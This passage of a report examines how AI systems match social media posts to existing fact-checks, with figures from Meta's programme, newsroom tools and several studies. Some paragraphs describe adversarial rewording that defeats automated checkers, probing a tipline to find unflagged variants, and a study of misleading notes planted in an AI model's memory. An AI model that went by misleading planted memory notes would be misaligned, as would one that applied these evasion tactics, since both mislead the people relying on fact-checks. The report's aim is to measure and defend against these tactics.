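Vykopal and colleagues tested language models on the kind of pairs a search would pass to them. An embedding model retrieved fact-checks for posts in 20 languages, and six annotators judged 16,000 of the pairs, half of which had a post and a fact-check in different languages. A pair counted as a match if the post implied the checked claim and the fact-check could help verify the post. Only 16% of the pairs met this standard, close to the 15% of flagged posts that were correct matches in the million-post example. The non-matches were difficult because the embedding model had already selected them as similar.

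The researchers tried seven open models with five kinds of prompt. One prompt contained only the question, and another added a description of the task. A "few-shot" prompt also gave ten solved examples. Of the other two, one instructed the model to reason step by step and the other to translate the texts into English first. The main score was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for matches and non-matches. A model that always answered "no" would get 46%. Cohere's Command R+ with a task description and Mistral Large with examples both scored 82%.

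The table shows some of the results for texts in their original languages. The precision figures come from applying the formula above to the reported error rates, with 16% of pairs matching.

| Model and prompt | Matches found | Non-matches wrongly accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, with examples | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Command R+, task description | 79% | 9% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, task description | 98% | 36% | 34% |
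| Llama 3.1 70B, task description | 95% | 27% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with examples | 21% | 3% | 57% |

Changing the prompt had much the same effect as moving a threshold. Adding examples made Llama reject most of the true matches it had accepted with only a description. With examples in the prompt, translating the texts into English raised its recall from 21% to 58%. A newsroom that changes its prompt or adds a language should measure false matches and missed matches again.

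These models are harder to adjust through their confidence, because they usually gave "yes" or "no" a probability close to 1. For Mistral Large without examples, the best cut-offs were 0.99 and 1.00 after rounding. Vykopal and colleagues chose cut-offs by Youden's index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, so a percentage point of each counts equally. But on the million-post platform, a point of recall is 10 posts and a point of the false-positive rate is 9,990.

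A judge can still help a lot after a search. If Mistral Large made errors at the same rates on the 5,895 flagged posts in the first row of the base-rate table, it would keep 729 of the 900 right matches and about 450 of the 4,995 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 15% to 62%, but overall recall would fall from 90% to 73%.

Vykopal and colleagues also reviewed 420 wrong answers. In about 65% of them, the model had accepted a pair because the two texts shared a topic. In one pair, the post repeated a story that only 9 of 75 vaccinated residents of a retirement home in Graz were still alive, while the fact-checked claim was that 70% of people in hospital with COVID-19 were fully vaccinated. Llama 3.1 70B identified one as being about deaths and the other about hospital patients, but still answered "yes" because both questioned the vaccine. The human labels are also imperfect, since the annotators'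 agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### The ClaimMatch dataset

Scores are much higher when the non-matches are easy. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025), in *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching*, built the ClaimMatch dataset from tweets and the Snopes fact-checks that answer them. It has 500 matching and 500 non-matching pairs. Each non-matching pair combines a tweet with another tweet's fact-check. They tested GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with 13 prompts. Some prompts asked whether the claims matched, some whether they meant the same thing, and others whether one followed from the other.

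Given ten solved examples, Mistral did best when the prompt asked whether both statements referred to the same event, with an F1 of 95.0%. Llama scored only 60.0% on that prompt but reached 91.8% when asked whether one statement guaranteed the other. Gemini had the highest score, 97.2%, with a combination of two prompts. An older model that the researchers had trained on 1,790 pairs scored 96.2%.

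Two embedding models scored only about 77%, probably mostly because of where the threshold was set. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga set it at the median similarity of true matches in a separate sample, so it was bound to reject about half of the true matches. A system that accepted half the true matches and rejected every non-match would be right 75% of the time, close to the embedding models' 78%.

In a follow-up paper, *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025), the same researchers had language models write the prompts. Mistral reached 96.9% with one of them, and Llama reached 94.3% with a prompt that asked whether the statements described "the same event, topic, or idea". That question works well when the non-matches are random, since two randomly paired claims rarely share a topic. A shared topic was the most common reason for a false match on Vykopal and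 colleagues' pairs, so the same prompt could do badly on them. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga suggest that the existing datasets may not be challenging enough.

Some of the recorded errors depend on what counts as a match. In one pair, the first claim is that the series *Friends* would stay on Netflix through 2019, and the second is that it would leave after 2018. ClaimMatch counts this as a match because the same evidence settles both. With some prompts, Mistral and Llama rejected the pair as contradictory, which is an error under ClaimMatch's rule but the right answer for a platform that attaches verdicts to posts. In another pair, a model rejected a match because one text gave a speed limit of 70 miles per hour and the other 72. When prompts used the words "true" and "false", some models began to assess whether the claims were true.

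ClaimMatch is also too small to show that a system is safe to automate. Even if a system correctly rejected all 500 non-matches, its real false-positive rate could be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), which would mean a precision of about 13% on the million-post platform. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 non-matches without an error.

### Newer models on related tasks

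All these models are far weaker than the ones available at the end of 2026. Tests from 2026 with newer models cover related tasks, not the matching of posts to fact-checks. In *Peerify* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether two claims taken from peer reviews expressed the same proposition and agreed with a human annotator on 89.3% of 150 pairs. Agreement was lowest, at 84%, for claims from a model that often wrote long claims or left out context, faults that are also common in social media posts.

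*FACTWASH* (2026) tested whether Claude models could recognise misleading notes in an AI assistant's memory, such as a rumour recorded as fact. On notes from real software, the model was nearly always right when it flagged one, but it missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged. Moving from Haiku 4.5 to the larger Sonnet 5 narrowed the gap but did not close it. In its explanations for the missed notes, the model typically wrote that the "core fact" had survived. In claim matching, the same reasoning might lead a model to treat a news report about the lemon-water rumour as a repeat of A, because the report contains A's core fact. A prompt that asks whether the writer endorses the claim might prevent this, and the study leaves open the possibility that a differently worded prompt could do better.

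Combining several models may also reduce errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared models with trained reviewers at deciding whether posts break a platform's rules. The best single models did slightly worse than one reviewer, but a majority vote of three models came within 1.8 points of the reviewer's F1 in one policy area and 0.6 in another. A vote among three people beat the single reviewer by about three points.

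### Full Fact's daily search

Matches are even rarer for Full Fact than for the hypothetical platform. Full Fact's slide deck *Bad information ruins lives* (2021) puts the number of matches among the 100,000 daily sentences at 0 to 10. The slides also say that 99% of sentences are not matches, but these numbers imply at least 99.99%. With 10 matches a day, even the best system in the base-rate table would find about 9 of them and wrongly match about 10 other sentences.

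Each sentence also has many chances to match the wrong fact-check. *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*, a News Machines newsletter report on talks by Full Fact staff in 2025, describes 10 million comparisons a day that yield only dozens of genuine matches. If there were 30 genuine matches and the system found them all, more than about one false match per 330,000 comparisons would make most of its alerts wrong.

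Full Fact makes matching easier by first removing predictions and other statements that its staff could not check, which reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Comparing the remaining sentences only with recent fact-checks also avoids some matches with outdated verdicts, since a claim about the inflation rate can be false one month and true the next.

More than 4,000 supporters labelled about 250,000 possible matches, and Full Fact used their labels to retrain its model. Corney reports that the retraining improved precision. Full Fact says the new model "still makes mistakes" but gives no error rate. Staff review new matches in a daily digest before acting on them, so a false match normally wastes a little of their time but does not reach the public.

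### ClaimCheck in the newsroom

Newtral's results show the base-rate effect in real data. Larraz and colleagues tested the same classifier on two sets of labelled pairs. It wrongly accepted about 16% of the non-matches in both sets, and it found 71% of the matches in the first set and 69% in the second. But 45% of the pairs matched in the first set and only 31% in the second, and precision fell from 80% to 67%. If only 5% had matched, precision would have been about 19%.

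They also measured the effect of a stricter threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, one of their models had a precision of 66% and a recall of 93%. Raising the threshold to 0.9986 increased precision to 79% but lowered recall to 81%. The threshold had to be that high because this model, like the ones Vykopal and colleagues tested, assigned very high confidence to most of its answers.

Journalists mark each of ClaimCheck's suggestions as similar or not, and the team uses their answers to evaluate the model. Larraz and colleagues give no precision figure from this newsroom use, but they report that finding more repeats makes the suggestions less precise, which increases the journalists' work and reduces their confidence in the tool. A tool that is usually wrong may therefore catch fewer repeats in practice, because people stop reading its alerts.

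Journalists can also catch errors that the software lacks the information to avoid. In one of Newtral's examples, it was true at one point that half of new employment contracts in Spain were permanent, but false that half of all contracts were. The two claims differ only by the word "new". If a regional president makes the first claim, they are probably referring to their own region, so a fact-check of the national figure does not answer it.

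### Reviewing matches and applying labels automatically

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed match is right, *W* the cost of acting on a wrong match and *M* the cost of missing a right one. Acting has an expected cost of *(1 − p)W*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. It is better to act when

*p > W / (W + M)*.

If a wrong public label does nine times as much harm as a missed repeat, the platform should label a post only when *p*, the probability that it repeats a debunked claim, is above 0.9. A tool that suggests matches to journalists should show every candidate with a *p* above 0.1 if a wrong suggestion does one-ninth as much harm as a missed repeat. The operator has to estimate *p* from labelled examples with a realistic share of non-matches, because a cosine similarity of 0.9 does not mean that the probability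 of a match is 0.9.

If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per post, the 5,895 flagged posts in the first row of the base-rate table would take 49 hours to review, about a working day for six people, and yield 900 confirmed matches. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, one person could review the day's posts in a little over eight hours. Without review, the less precise system would put nearly 5,000 wrong labels on posts every day. Many of these labels might go on denials, warning readers about people who were correcting the false claim. Choi and Ferrara found that people who correct false claims tend to have slightly more followers and older accounts than those who spread them.

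A system can combine both approaches by using two thresholds. It labels posts above the higher one automatically, ignores those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. Meedan's tipline system divided work between software and staff in a similar way. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies the idea to language models that judge factual answers. The model's verdict stands if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it searches the web, and if its confidence is still too low, it passes the case to a person. The method sets its thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. For claim matching, such a guarantee would be unreliable if operators changed their wording after the thresholds were set.

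With two thresholds, rewording can create more work for the platform even when it does not hide a claim. A thousand exact copies of A would all score above the higher threshold and get labels automatically. A thousand different rewordings might score between the two thresholds, and a reviewer spending 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to check them.

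## What platforms and fact-checking networks do with matches

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs the largest system for reusing fact-checks. Much like a system with two thresholds, it automatically labels copies of a post that a fact-checker has rated and sends posts that make the same claim in other words to people, who have time for only some of them.

### How one rating reaches many posts

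Outside the United States, Meta pays independent organisations to rate public posts. A fact-checker finds a post through their own reporting or in Meta's queue of suspected misinformation, writes an article about it, and gives it a rating such as False, Altered or Partly False. The fact-checker also tells Meta which part is wrong, for example the caption, the video, or the two together. Meta's software then looks for posts in which that part is the same or nearly the same, and gives them the same rating.

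Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report, submitted in March 2026 and updated in June, describes what happens to posts that fact-checkers have rated. (The Code is a set of commitments that platforms, fact-checkers and others drew up with the European Commission.) Meta adds a notice with more context to rated posts. Facebook shows posts rated False or Altered to far fewer people and notifies users who are about to share them. Pages and accounts that keep posting such material temporarily lose recommendations, advertising and income. If the matching software misses a reworded claim, the person who posted it avoids the notice and may also avoid the penalties for repeat offenders.

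### About 142 posts per article

Between July and December 2025, Meta labelled over 17 million pieces of content on Facebook in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It used over 120,000 fact-check articles to do so. That makes

*17,000,000 / 120,000 ≈ 142*

labelled posts per article. Meta counts the articles it used in those months, so some of them may be years old. It also gives the number used in each of the 30 countries, and these add up to about 860,000. The average article therefore labelled posts in about seven countries, so fact-checks already cross borders on a large scale within Meta's system.

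The ratio of labelled posts to articles shows how far each article spreads, but not how many reworded posts the software missed. Nobody outside Meta knows how many posts repeat the claims in those articles, so outsiders can't calculate recall, the share of those posts that were labelled. The ratio would be 142 posts per article whether the software found 85% of 20 million repeats or 10% of 170 million.

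Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which certifies fact-checkers in Europe, cites over 27 million labelled pieces of content on Facebook for the same six months of 2024, so the total fell by more than a third in a year. More rewording could explain the drop, but so could fewer false posts, fewer ratings, or a change in how Meta counts.

A comparison with Instagram suggests that label counts depend heavily on something other than the amount of misinformation. Instagram has slightly more monthly users in the EU than Facebook (289 million and 263 million), yet Meta labelled only about 280,000 pieces of content there, one-sixtieth of the 17 million on Facebook. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* found only about twice as much misinformation on Facebook as on Instagram, 15% against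 8% of posts in samples weighted by views. Facebook users may reshare the same item more often, or the software may match Facebook's formats better. Meta doesn't break the label counts down by format, so it is also unclear how many of the labelled Facebook items were text posts.

Meta also reports how often people start to share a labelled Facebook post and then stop. The rate was between 49% and 60% in the EU's five most populous countries and 29% in Romania. Without the same rate for unlabelled posts, it's impossible to tell how many of these shares the labels prevented.

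### The Duterte video

In March 2025 the Philippine authorities sent former president Rodrigo Duterte to the Netherlands to face charges at the International Criminal Court. A few days later, a Facebook user posted footage of a protest in Serbia with the word "Netherland" across it and audio of people chanting Duterte's name. It got about 100,000 views. Three Philippine fact-checking organisations had rated similar videos False, but this one also had a patriotic song in the background, and Meta's software did not extend the rating to it. Meta put the video in the fact-checkers' queue, where posts expire after seven days, but nobody reviewed it.

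A user took the case to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. When the Board announced the case, Rappler (2025) objected to any suggestion that fact-checkers had chosen not to rate the video. It pointed out that Rappler itself, Vera Files and the news agency AFP had all rated versions of it. The matching had failed to apply those ratings to the version in this case.

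The European Fact-Checking Standards Network said in a comment on the programme that Meta's software finds identical or near-identical versions of a checked claim. It added that fact-checkers can adjust the matching, for instance by restricting it to whole posts instead of just a photograph. The network also argued that the matches are accurate. In the last three months of 2024, Facebook users made 76,161 complaints about reduced distribution of fact-checked posts, and Meta reversed its decision in 3.25% of them, compared with 54% for hate speech. On Instagram, 10.7% of complaints about fact-checked posts led to a reversal, but there were far fewer complaints.

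Those figures are fair evidence that the labels rarely end up on the wrong post, although they cover only people who complained, and Meta itself ruled on the complaints. They don't cover missed posts, because people whose false posts go unlabelled have no reason to complain. The network also has a financial interest in the programme, because Meta pays many of its members.

In its November 2025 decision, *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, the Oversight Board let the post stay up but found that Meta should have treated it as near-identical to the rated videos, because the song did not change the false claim. The Board noted that people who spread disinformation make small changes to avoid a match, and that Meta's approach does not work well against them. But it accepted that current software may be unable to make this judgement at scale, because someone may add a new soundtrack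 to criticise the video. It recommended a separate queue in which fact-checkers would see posts that are similar, but not near-identical, to ones they have already rated.

Meta declined to build anything new. In its reply, published in *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025), Meta classes the queue as work it already does. When a fact-checker submits an article, matching models search for other posts that might make the same claim and show them to the fact-checker. Meta therefore has software for finding looser matches, but it leaves the decision to people.

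A queue like this helps only if someone has time to work through it. If all 17 million labelled posts had been rewordings that a person had to confirm, at 30 seconds each, the work would take about 142,000 hours, or six months of full-time work for roughly 160 people. Meta could easily afford this, but the fact-checkers who would have to do the work mostly belong to small organisations.

A similar case followed in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. A Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings and presented it as live footage from the Israeli city of Haifa. AFP had already identified a very similar TikTok video as fake, but the post got more than 700,000 views without a label. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) decision suggests that text added to the video may have prevented a match, and argues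 that extending ratings to very similar videos "could have significantly limited the potential harm". If the added text was the reason, the software did not meet Meta's own rule, which allows for minor differences in text laid over a video.

### Which rewordings the rules cover

Meta told the Board that near-identical content has "minor variations in formatting or overlay text" and conveys the same debunked claim. Meta does not automatically label content that differs more than this, because a small change in phrasing can make a false claim true. The sentence saying that lemon water "eases" the flu is an example of such a change.

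But the rule also excludes C, which rewords all of A and keeps its meaning. Even if better embeddings let Meta's software recognise C perfectly, the rule would only allow it to suggest C to a fact-checker. The table shows how the rules apply to several posts outside the United States. The answers for the lemon-water sentences assume that a fact-checker has rated a text post containing A.

| New post | Does the existing rating apply automatically? |
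|---|---|
| An exact copy of A | Yes |
| B, with "BREAKING" in front | Probably, as a minor variation |
| C, the rewording | No |
| A rated photograph with a new caption, where the fact-checker rated only the photograph | Yes |
| The same photograph with a new caption, where the fact-checker rated photograph and caption together | No |
| A, as a politician's own statement | No, because fact-checkers in the programme can't rate politicians' speech |

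Meta's documents also leave it somewhat unclear how the company handles text posts. Its EU report includes text-only posts among the formats it matches automatically, but its reply to the Board mentions automatic labels only for duplicate videos and images. Neither document gives a threshold or an example of a reworded text post.

The two photograph rows describe a real weakness. Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board Case of Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) summarises an earlier case in which fact-checkers had rated posts with the same altered video but different captions. Because they had rated the video and caption together, the software labelled only posts whose video and caption both nearly matched those of a rated post. Anyone could have avoided the label by having a language model rewrite only the caption. A fact-checker can prevent this by rating the video alone,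 but then the software also labels posts whose captions warn that the video is fake.

Meta's programme excludes politicians for non-technical reasons. When ClaimCheck finds a politician repeating a refuted claim, Newtral's journalists can publish a correction, but the same match on Facebook would not produce a label. Matching politicians' statements may therefore be more useful to a newsroom than to Meta's programme.

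### The programme in late 2026

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and move to Community Notes, which users write and other users rate. Even a correct match can no longer trigger a Meta fact-checking label on an American post.

Elsewhere the programme continues, but its future is uncertain. Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026) reported in September that Meta was starting to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Officially, fact-checking stays in place there for now, but Meta has hinted that it could end after the test. The Oversight Board and fact-checkers would prefer the two systems to work together, partly because only 3% of the items that AFP had debunked also had a note on Instagram.

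Meta says in its report that it will keep its fact-checking commitments in Europe "under review" in light of changes such as Community Notes. But in August 2026, Meta and TikTok agreed under EU pressure to fact-check misinformation about the border of Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*. Nearly 100 people had died in a surge at the border in July.

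In 2025, Google decided to stop displaying ClaimReview verdicts in its search results. This removed one of the main incentives for adding ClaimReview code to articles, and fact-checkers with little time may stop adding it. Articles without the code are harder for matching systems to find, however the claim is worded.

Lack of money is the larger threat to the archives. At GlobalFact, the fact-checkers' annual conference, held in Vilnius in June 2026, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, Angie Drobnic Holan, described business models "undercut by AI-generated summaries and monopolistic platforms". Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, also found that participants felt their movement had survived. Holan's description fits what organisations reported about their finances in the network's survey. If they publish fewer fact-checks,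 there will be fewer to match new claims against.

### What fact-checkers can see

Fact-checkers mostly don't know which posts Meta's software has matched. If they did, they could help find the rewordings it misses. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared the platforms' reports under the EU Code with a survey of 41 fact-checking experts in 21 EU countries. Respondents rarely knew whether their work had led to a label or reduced a post's reach. They described dashboards unsuited to independent analysis and data connections that were limited, broken or missing. One wrote that the only figures available were in the platforms' own reports, and "we can't verify that it is accurate".

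The respondents rated 50 agreements with platforms, 36 of them with Facebook or Instagram. They generally considered Meta's programme good or fair, Microsoft Bing's mostly poor, and TikTok's poor or very poor. One respondent called Meta's programme outstanding but complained that "yearly contracts make it difficult to establish a consistent team". A consistent team helps with matching because experienced staff are more likely to recognise an old claim in new words.

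The survey is small, and Botan does not present it as statistically representative. It also dates from February 2025, so the answers describe the programme just after Meta's announcement about the United States. Some of her criticisms of the platforms' reports are now outdated. For example, the reports she examined did not name Meta's partners, but the latest report lists them by country.

The complaint about unverifiable figures still holds. One table in Meta's latest report lists over 2,600 labelled Instagram posts for Ireland and over 20,000 for Iceland, while another table swaps the two figures. The second version is far more plausible because Ireland has many more people. The error is harmless, but outsiders could spot it only because Meta published the figures twice.

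Science Feedback's measurements don't depend on the platforms' own counts. Its SIMODS project collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. For each platform and country, fact-checkers judged 500 posts, chosen so that a post with a million views was 100 times as likely to appear as one with 10,000. Misinformation made up about 25% of the TikTok sample, the highest share, and 1% of the LinkedIn sample. The samples covered only posts on five contentious topics, such as health and migration, not everything users see. The researchers also chose half of their search terms for being ambiguous or common in false claims, which may raise the shares.

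The published indicators don't include the share of false posts that repeat an already checked claim. Health claims made up about 43% of the misinformation, and a claim like A stays false for years, so old fact-checks could probably apply to many of these posts. The researchers also found that on X, accounts that repeatedly post misinformation got about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with a similar number of followers. Action against these accounts would cover all their posts regardless of wording, but the accounts may be spreading many different claims rather than rewording one.

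A sample like this could also supply the missing *N* from the ratio above. Fact-checkers could search the archives for each post they judged false, count the posts that repeat a checked claim, and see how many of those had a label. Because they would read the posts themselves, the count would include rewordings the software missed.

### Sharing fact-checks

Organisations that don't share their work repeat the same checks. If three of them each spend 16 hours checking claim A, the total is 48 hours. If one checks it and the other two each spend half an hour making sure that its article applies, the total is 17 hours. The saving isn't always this large, or even desirable, because a second check can catch an error in the first, and a claim about a country's hospitals needs local evidence.

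The EU Code provides for a common repository of fact-checks, governed by fact-checkers' representatives, and for ways of using it across platforms and languages. Meta marks both measures "N/A" in its report. Botan more modestly proposes that platforms give fact-checkers multi-year contracts and standardised, machine-readable data with a traceable origin.

Meta's record of which posts it linked to which article would be the most useful data for matching. Each link that a person has confirmed is an example of the same claim in different words, and the 17 million labels probably include many copies but also some varied wording. The MultiClaim dataset already uses a small part of this record, since it took some of its links from warnings on Facebook and Instagram posts. If Meta ended the programme in more countries without sharing the record, fact-checkers there would keep their articles but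 lose most of the evidence of how people had rephrased the claims.

### Storing several wordings of a claim

An archive usually stores one version of each claim, but nothing prevents it from storing more. A search can then compare a new post *p* with every stored wording *w₁* to *w_k* and keep the best score:

*score(p) = max [ sim(p, w₁), …, sim(p, w_k) ]*.

The new rewording "Warm water with lemon will get rid of your influenza in 48 hours" shares only two words with A, "water" and "lemon", but eight with C. If a fact-checker has confirmed C as a version of A and added it to the archive, even a search that only counts shared words has a good chance of finding the right article. The language models that make rewording easy could also write further versions in advance, so preparing for it would be easy too.

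Each extra wording also adds a chance of matching the wrong post. If one wording wrongly flags 0.01% of unrelated posts, ten could flag up to 0.1%. On the platform with a million posts a day, that would mean about 1,000 wrong matches instead of 100. The real increase would be smaller because similar wordings tend to flag the same posts. But fact-checkers would still have to keep loose versions, such as "hot lemon water helps with the flu", out of the archive.

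### Tiplines as a source of new wordings

Tiplines can supply wordings that no one would find by searching public posts. WhatsApp encrypts private messages, so neither the company nor a fact-checker can scan them for repeats of a debunked claim. Both depend on users to forward what they receive. Each forwarded message shows how people are wording the claim at that moment, in their own language and often with local slang.

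Meedan's tipline system leaves less certain matches to staff. The matches that staff confirm are the most useful ones to add to a tipline's archive, because they are rewordings the software was unsure about. Once a rewording is in the archive, the next person who forwards a similar version can get an answer without waiting for staff.

An operator could exploit the same automatic replies by sending a hundred rewordings of A to the tipline, seeing which ones bring back the fact-check, and spreading the others. Limits on how many messages one phone number can send would slow this down, and a hundred versions of one claim from a few numbers in a short time would look suspicious.

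### Grouping posts to find the accounts behind them

The VIGINUM researchers recommend grouping posts by meaning to expose accounts that work together. An analyst reviews each group before anyone acts, so the similarity threshold can be looser than Meta's rule for near-identical content, and C and A can go into the same group even if nobody has decided whether one fact-check covers both.

Similar messages don't prove coordination, since ordinary people repeat one another. Analysts need other evidence, such as the batches of accounts created on the same day that helped expose the PromptPasta network. Evidence about accounts also led to the removal of the Haifa video, after matching had failed and six users had reported the post without result. When the Oversight Board asked about the accounts behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three of them for misrepresenting their identity,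 abusing engagement and having links to a disabled account. This removed the page and everything on it, whatever the wording. The Board concluded that enforcing the rules on account behaviour could have prevented the harm without relying on labels, which often fail to reach the post.

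## Checking each post afresh instead of matching it

An AI system that researched every post afresh would not need to recognise C as a repeat of A. It could look up the evidence on lemon water and flu each time someone made the claim, however they worded it. No newsroom could do this when every check took a person hours or days, but software can now do much of the research.

Mike Caulfield makes the strongest case for this approach in *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026). Caulfield, who has eight years' experience building automated fact-checkers, made an agent, a program in which a language model plans and runs its own searches. After tuning it on a couple of hundred examples, he ran it overnight on 82 photos newly collected from X, and it was finishing the next morning.

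One post claimed to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also pointed out that the shelf behind the children held Xbox copies of the game, which did not go on sale until June 2005. For a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, it found the original photograph from a film set in Melbourne, in which he wears a T-shirt and a miniskirt.

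Caulfield predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. His examples are impressive, but he picked them himself and gives no error rate for the 82. He also says the results need human validation. The agent could not read SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-generated images, so he added that check by hand for a couple of photos.

Many of the 82 checks relied on older fact-checks. Some photos were variations on an old fake, and others were the same picture that someone had debunked ten years earlier. Caulfield considers this normal, because "most fact-checking is in fact rehashing", but he does not count how many of the checks depended on earlier work. When the agent relied on an older fact-check, it was matching claims, with the whole web as its archive. Recognising an old photo does not depend on wording, so his test is weak evidence about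 reworded text such as C.

### RealTiCheck and the seven fact-checkers

Arya and colleagues tested RealTiCheck, their verification system, much more thoroughly. Sprawdzam To's *AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026), an article on a Polish fact-checking site, describes how it works. RealTiCheck writes five different questions about a claim, partly to find evidence against it, and takes the first ten search results for each. It then splits the articles into short passages and judges whether they support the claim. The user can restrict the search to chosen news sites.

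The passages often disagree, so the system needs a rule for combining them. If four out of ten passages support a claim, RealTiCheck labels it supported at a threshold of 25% but not at 75%. Arya and colleagues were surprised that a majority vote often did worse than a chosen threshold. One likely reason is that a given detail is missing from most articles about an event, so a true detail can fail to get a majority.

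On benchmark datasets the system reached a macro-F1 of 0.81, better than comparable earlier systems. Using only mainstream news improved the score by 5.9%, using only relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%.

The researchers then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old. Two people checked each claim, and a third decided the 47 on which they disagreed. The table compares RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts with the fact-checkers' verdicts.

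| Claims | Threshold or group | Result for "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| All 174 | 75% of evidence must support the claim | Precision 0.88 |
| All 174 | 25% of evidence must support the claim | F1 0.83 |
| 127 | The first two fact-checkers agreed | F1 0.87 |

The University of California San Diego, where the project is based, announced that RealTiCheck agreed with the fact-checkers 87% of the time. Sprawdzam To could not find out how the university calculated this figure. The closest figure in the paper is the F1 score of 0.87, which covers only the 127 easier claims and is not a rate of agreement.

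Sprawdzam To also draws attention to a more worrying result. At one setting, the fact-checkers agreed with 84% of RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts but disagreed with seven in ten of its "not supported" verdicts. These two figures imply that most of the claims had support. If RealTiCheck called a share *q* of the claims supported, the fact-checkers found support for

*0.84q + 0.70(1 − q)*

of them, which is between 70% and 84% for any *q*. A program that called every claim supported would have a recall of 1 and a precision of at least 0.70, so its F1 would be at least 2 × 0.70 / 1.70, or about 0.82. RealTiCheck's 0.83 is hardly better. The precision of 0.88 is stronger evidence that it can separate supported claims from the rest, because answering "supported" every time would be right for at most 84% of them.

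The weak "not supported" verdicts matter most for misinformation. Deepak Kumar, one of the researchers, says that RealTiCheck reports whether sources contain evidence for a claim, not whether the claim is true. News reports may not mention a bridge closure that the authorities confirm an hour later, or lemon water curing the flu. RealTiCheck could call both claims unsupported, although only the second is false. An existing fact-check explains why a claim is wrong, so correctly matching a post to one provides more information than a failed search for evidence.

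Earlier systems had similar trouble. *OpenFactCheck* (2024) found that automatic checkers struggled to detect false claims, perhaps because searches for them tend to return unhelpful evidence. RealTiCheck can also make the opposite mistake when an article confirms only part of a claim. For example, a report that a protest took place does not confirm how many people attended. The researchers tested RealTiCheck only on English text with American sources, so its accuracy in Polish or Hindi is unknown.

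### AI writers on Community Notes

X already lets AI systems write Community Notes. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, Renée DiResta (2026) describes a bot she built to correct rumours about the American elections in November. The bot monitors users' requests for notes on election posts. Several language models then select posts, look for evidence, draft notes and check one another's drafts. DiResta approves each note before submitting it, and X shows it under the post only if enough users with differing views rate it as fair and accurate.

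Finding the evidence was harder than DiResta expected. State and local government websites often block bots, and so do social platforms, where election officials may post explanations. The bot could read posts on X if she paid for access. Otherwise it has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information somewhere it can reach.

Election rumours show both the appeal of fresh checking and its limits. DiResta writes that the same stories about dead voters, destroyed ballots and suspicious machines return every year with new places and details. A fact-check of discarded envelopes in one county does not establish what happened in another, so matching alone cannot settle the new rumour. An AI system checking it afresh also cannot settle it until someone who knows what happened has explained it, and on election day officials are busy running the election.

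A good note may also never appear. After a mayoral election in Los Angeles, influencers presented changing vote totals on the Associated Press website as proof of fraud. Fact-checkers quickly wrote articles, and both people and AI systems submitted notes. None of the notes got enough agreement from raters, a problem that better research would not have solved.

According to DiResta, X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. X therefore both hosts the posts and drafts most of the AI-written corrections, although users still decide which ones to show. DiResta says X's owner, Elon Musk, frequently amplifies election conspiracy theories, so it is important for outsiders to know which posts X's AI writers cover and which they skip.

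### The search inside a fresh check

RealTiCheck, Caulfield's agent and DiResta's bot all depend on search, which matches the words or meaning of a post to existing pages, so rewording can affect a fresh check too. This was especially clear in older systems. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) describes one that sent each claim to Google word for word and used the first ten results as evidence, so the poster's wording directly determined what it found.

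Writing several questions reduces this dependence. Suppose each question has a 40% chance of missing the evidence that settles a claim. If five questions failed independently, the chance that all of them missed it would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The real chance is higher because the same model writes all five from the same post, so misreading the post could affect every question. For C, though, a model should easily be able to ask whether lemon water cures the flu. Searching with that question restores the fact-checker's vocabulary, much as claim normalization does.

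A fresh check can also succeed without the earlier fact-check. If the fact-check of A is missed, a matching system cannot give a verdict on C, but an agent may still find medical guidance on treating influenza. This advantage is smaller for a fabricated quotation or an invented incident, because an earlier fact-check may be the only page that addresses the claim.

Deliberate rewording can still greatly reduce a checker's accuracy. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, reworded claims cut the accuracy of one search-based checker from 78.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, and that of two others by 15 to 16 points.

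In the same paper, a version of GPT-4o with web search judged 90.5% of the claims correctly in their original wording. The researchers had expected a high score because the model can often find a fact-checking article that contains the claim and its verdict. A benchmark built from old claims may therefore measure how well a system finds published verdicts more than how well it checks claims itself.

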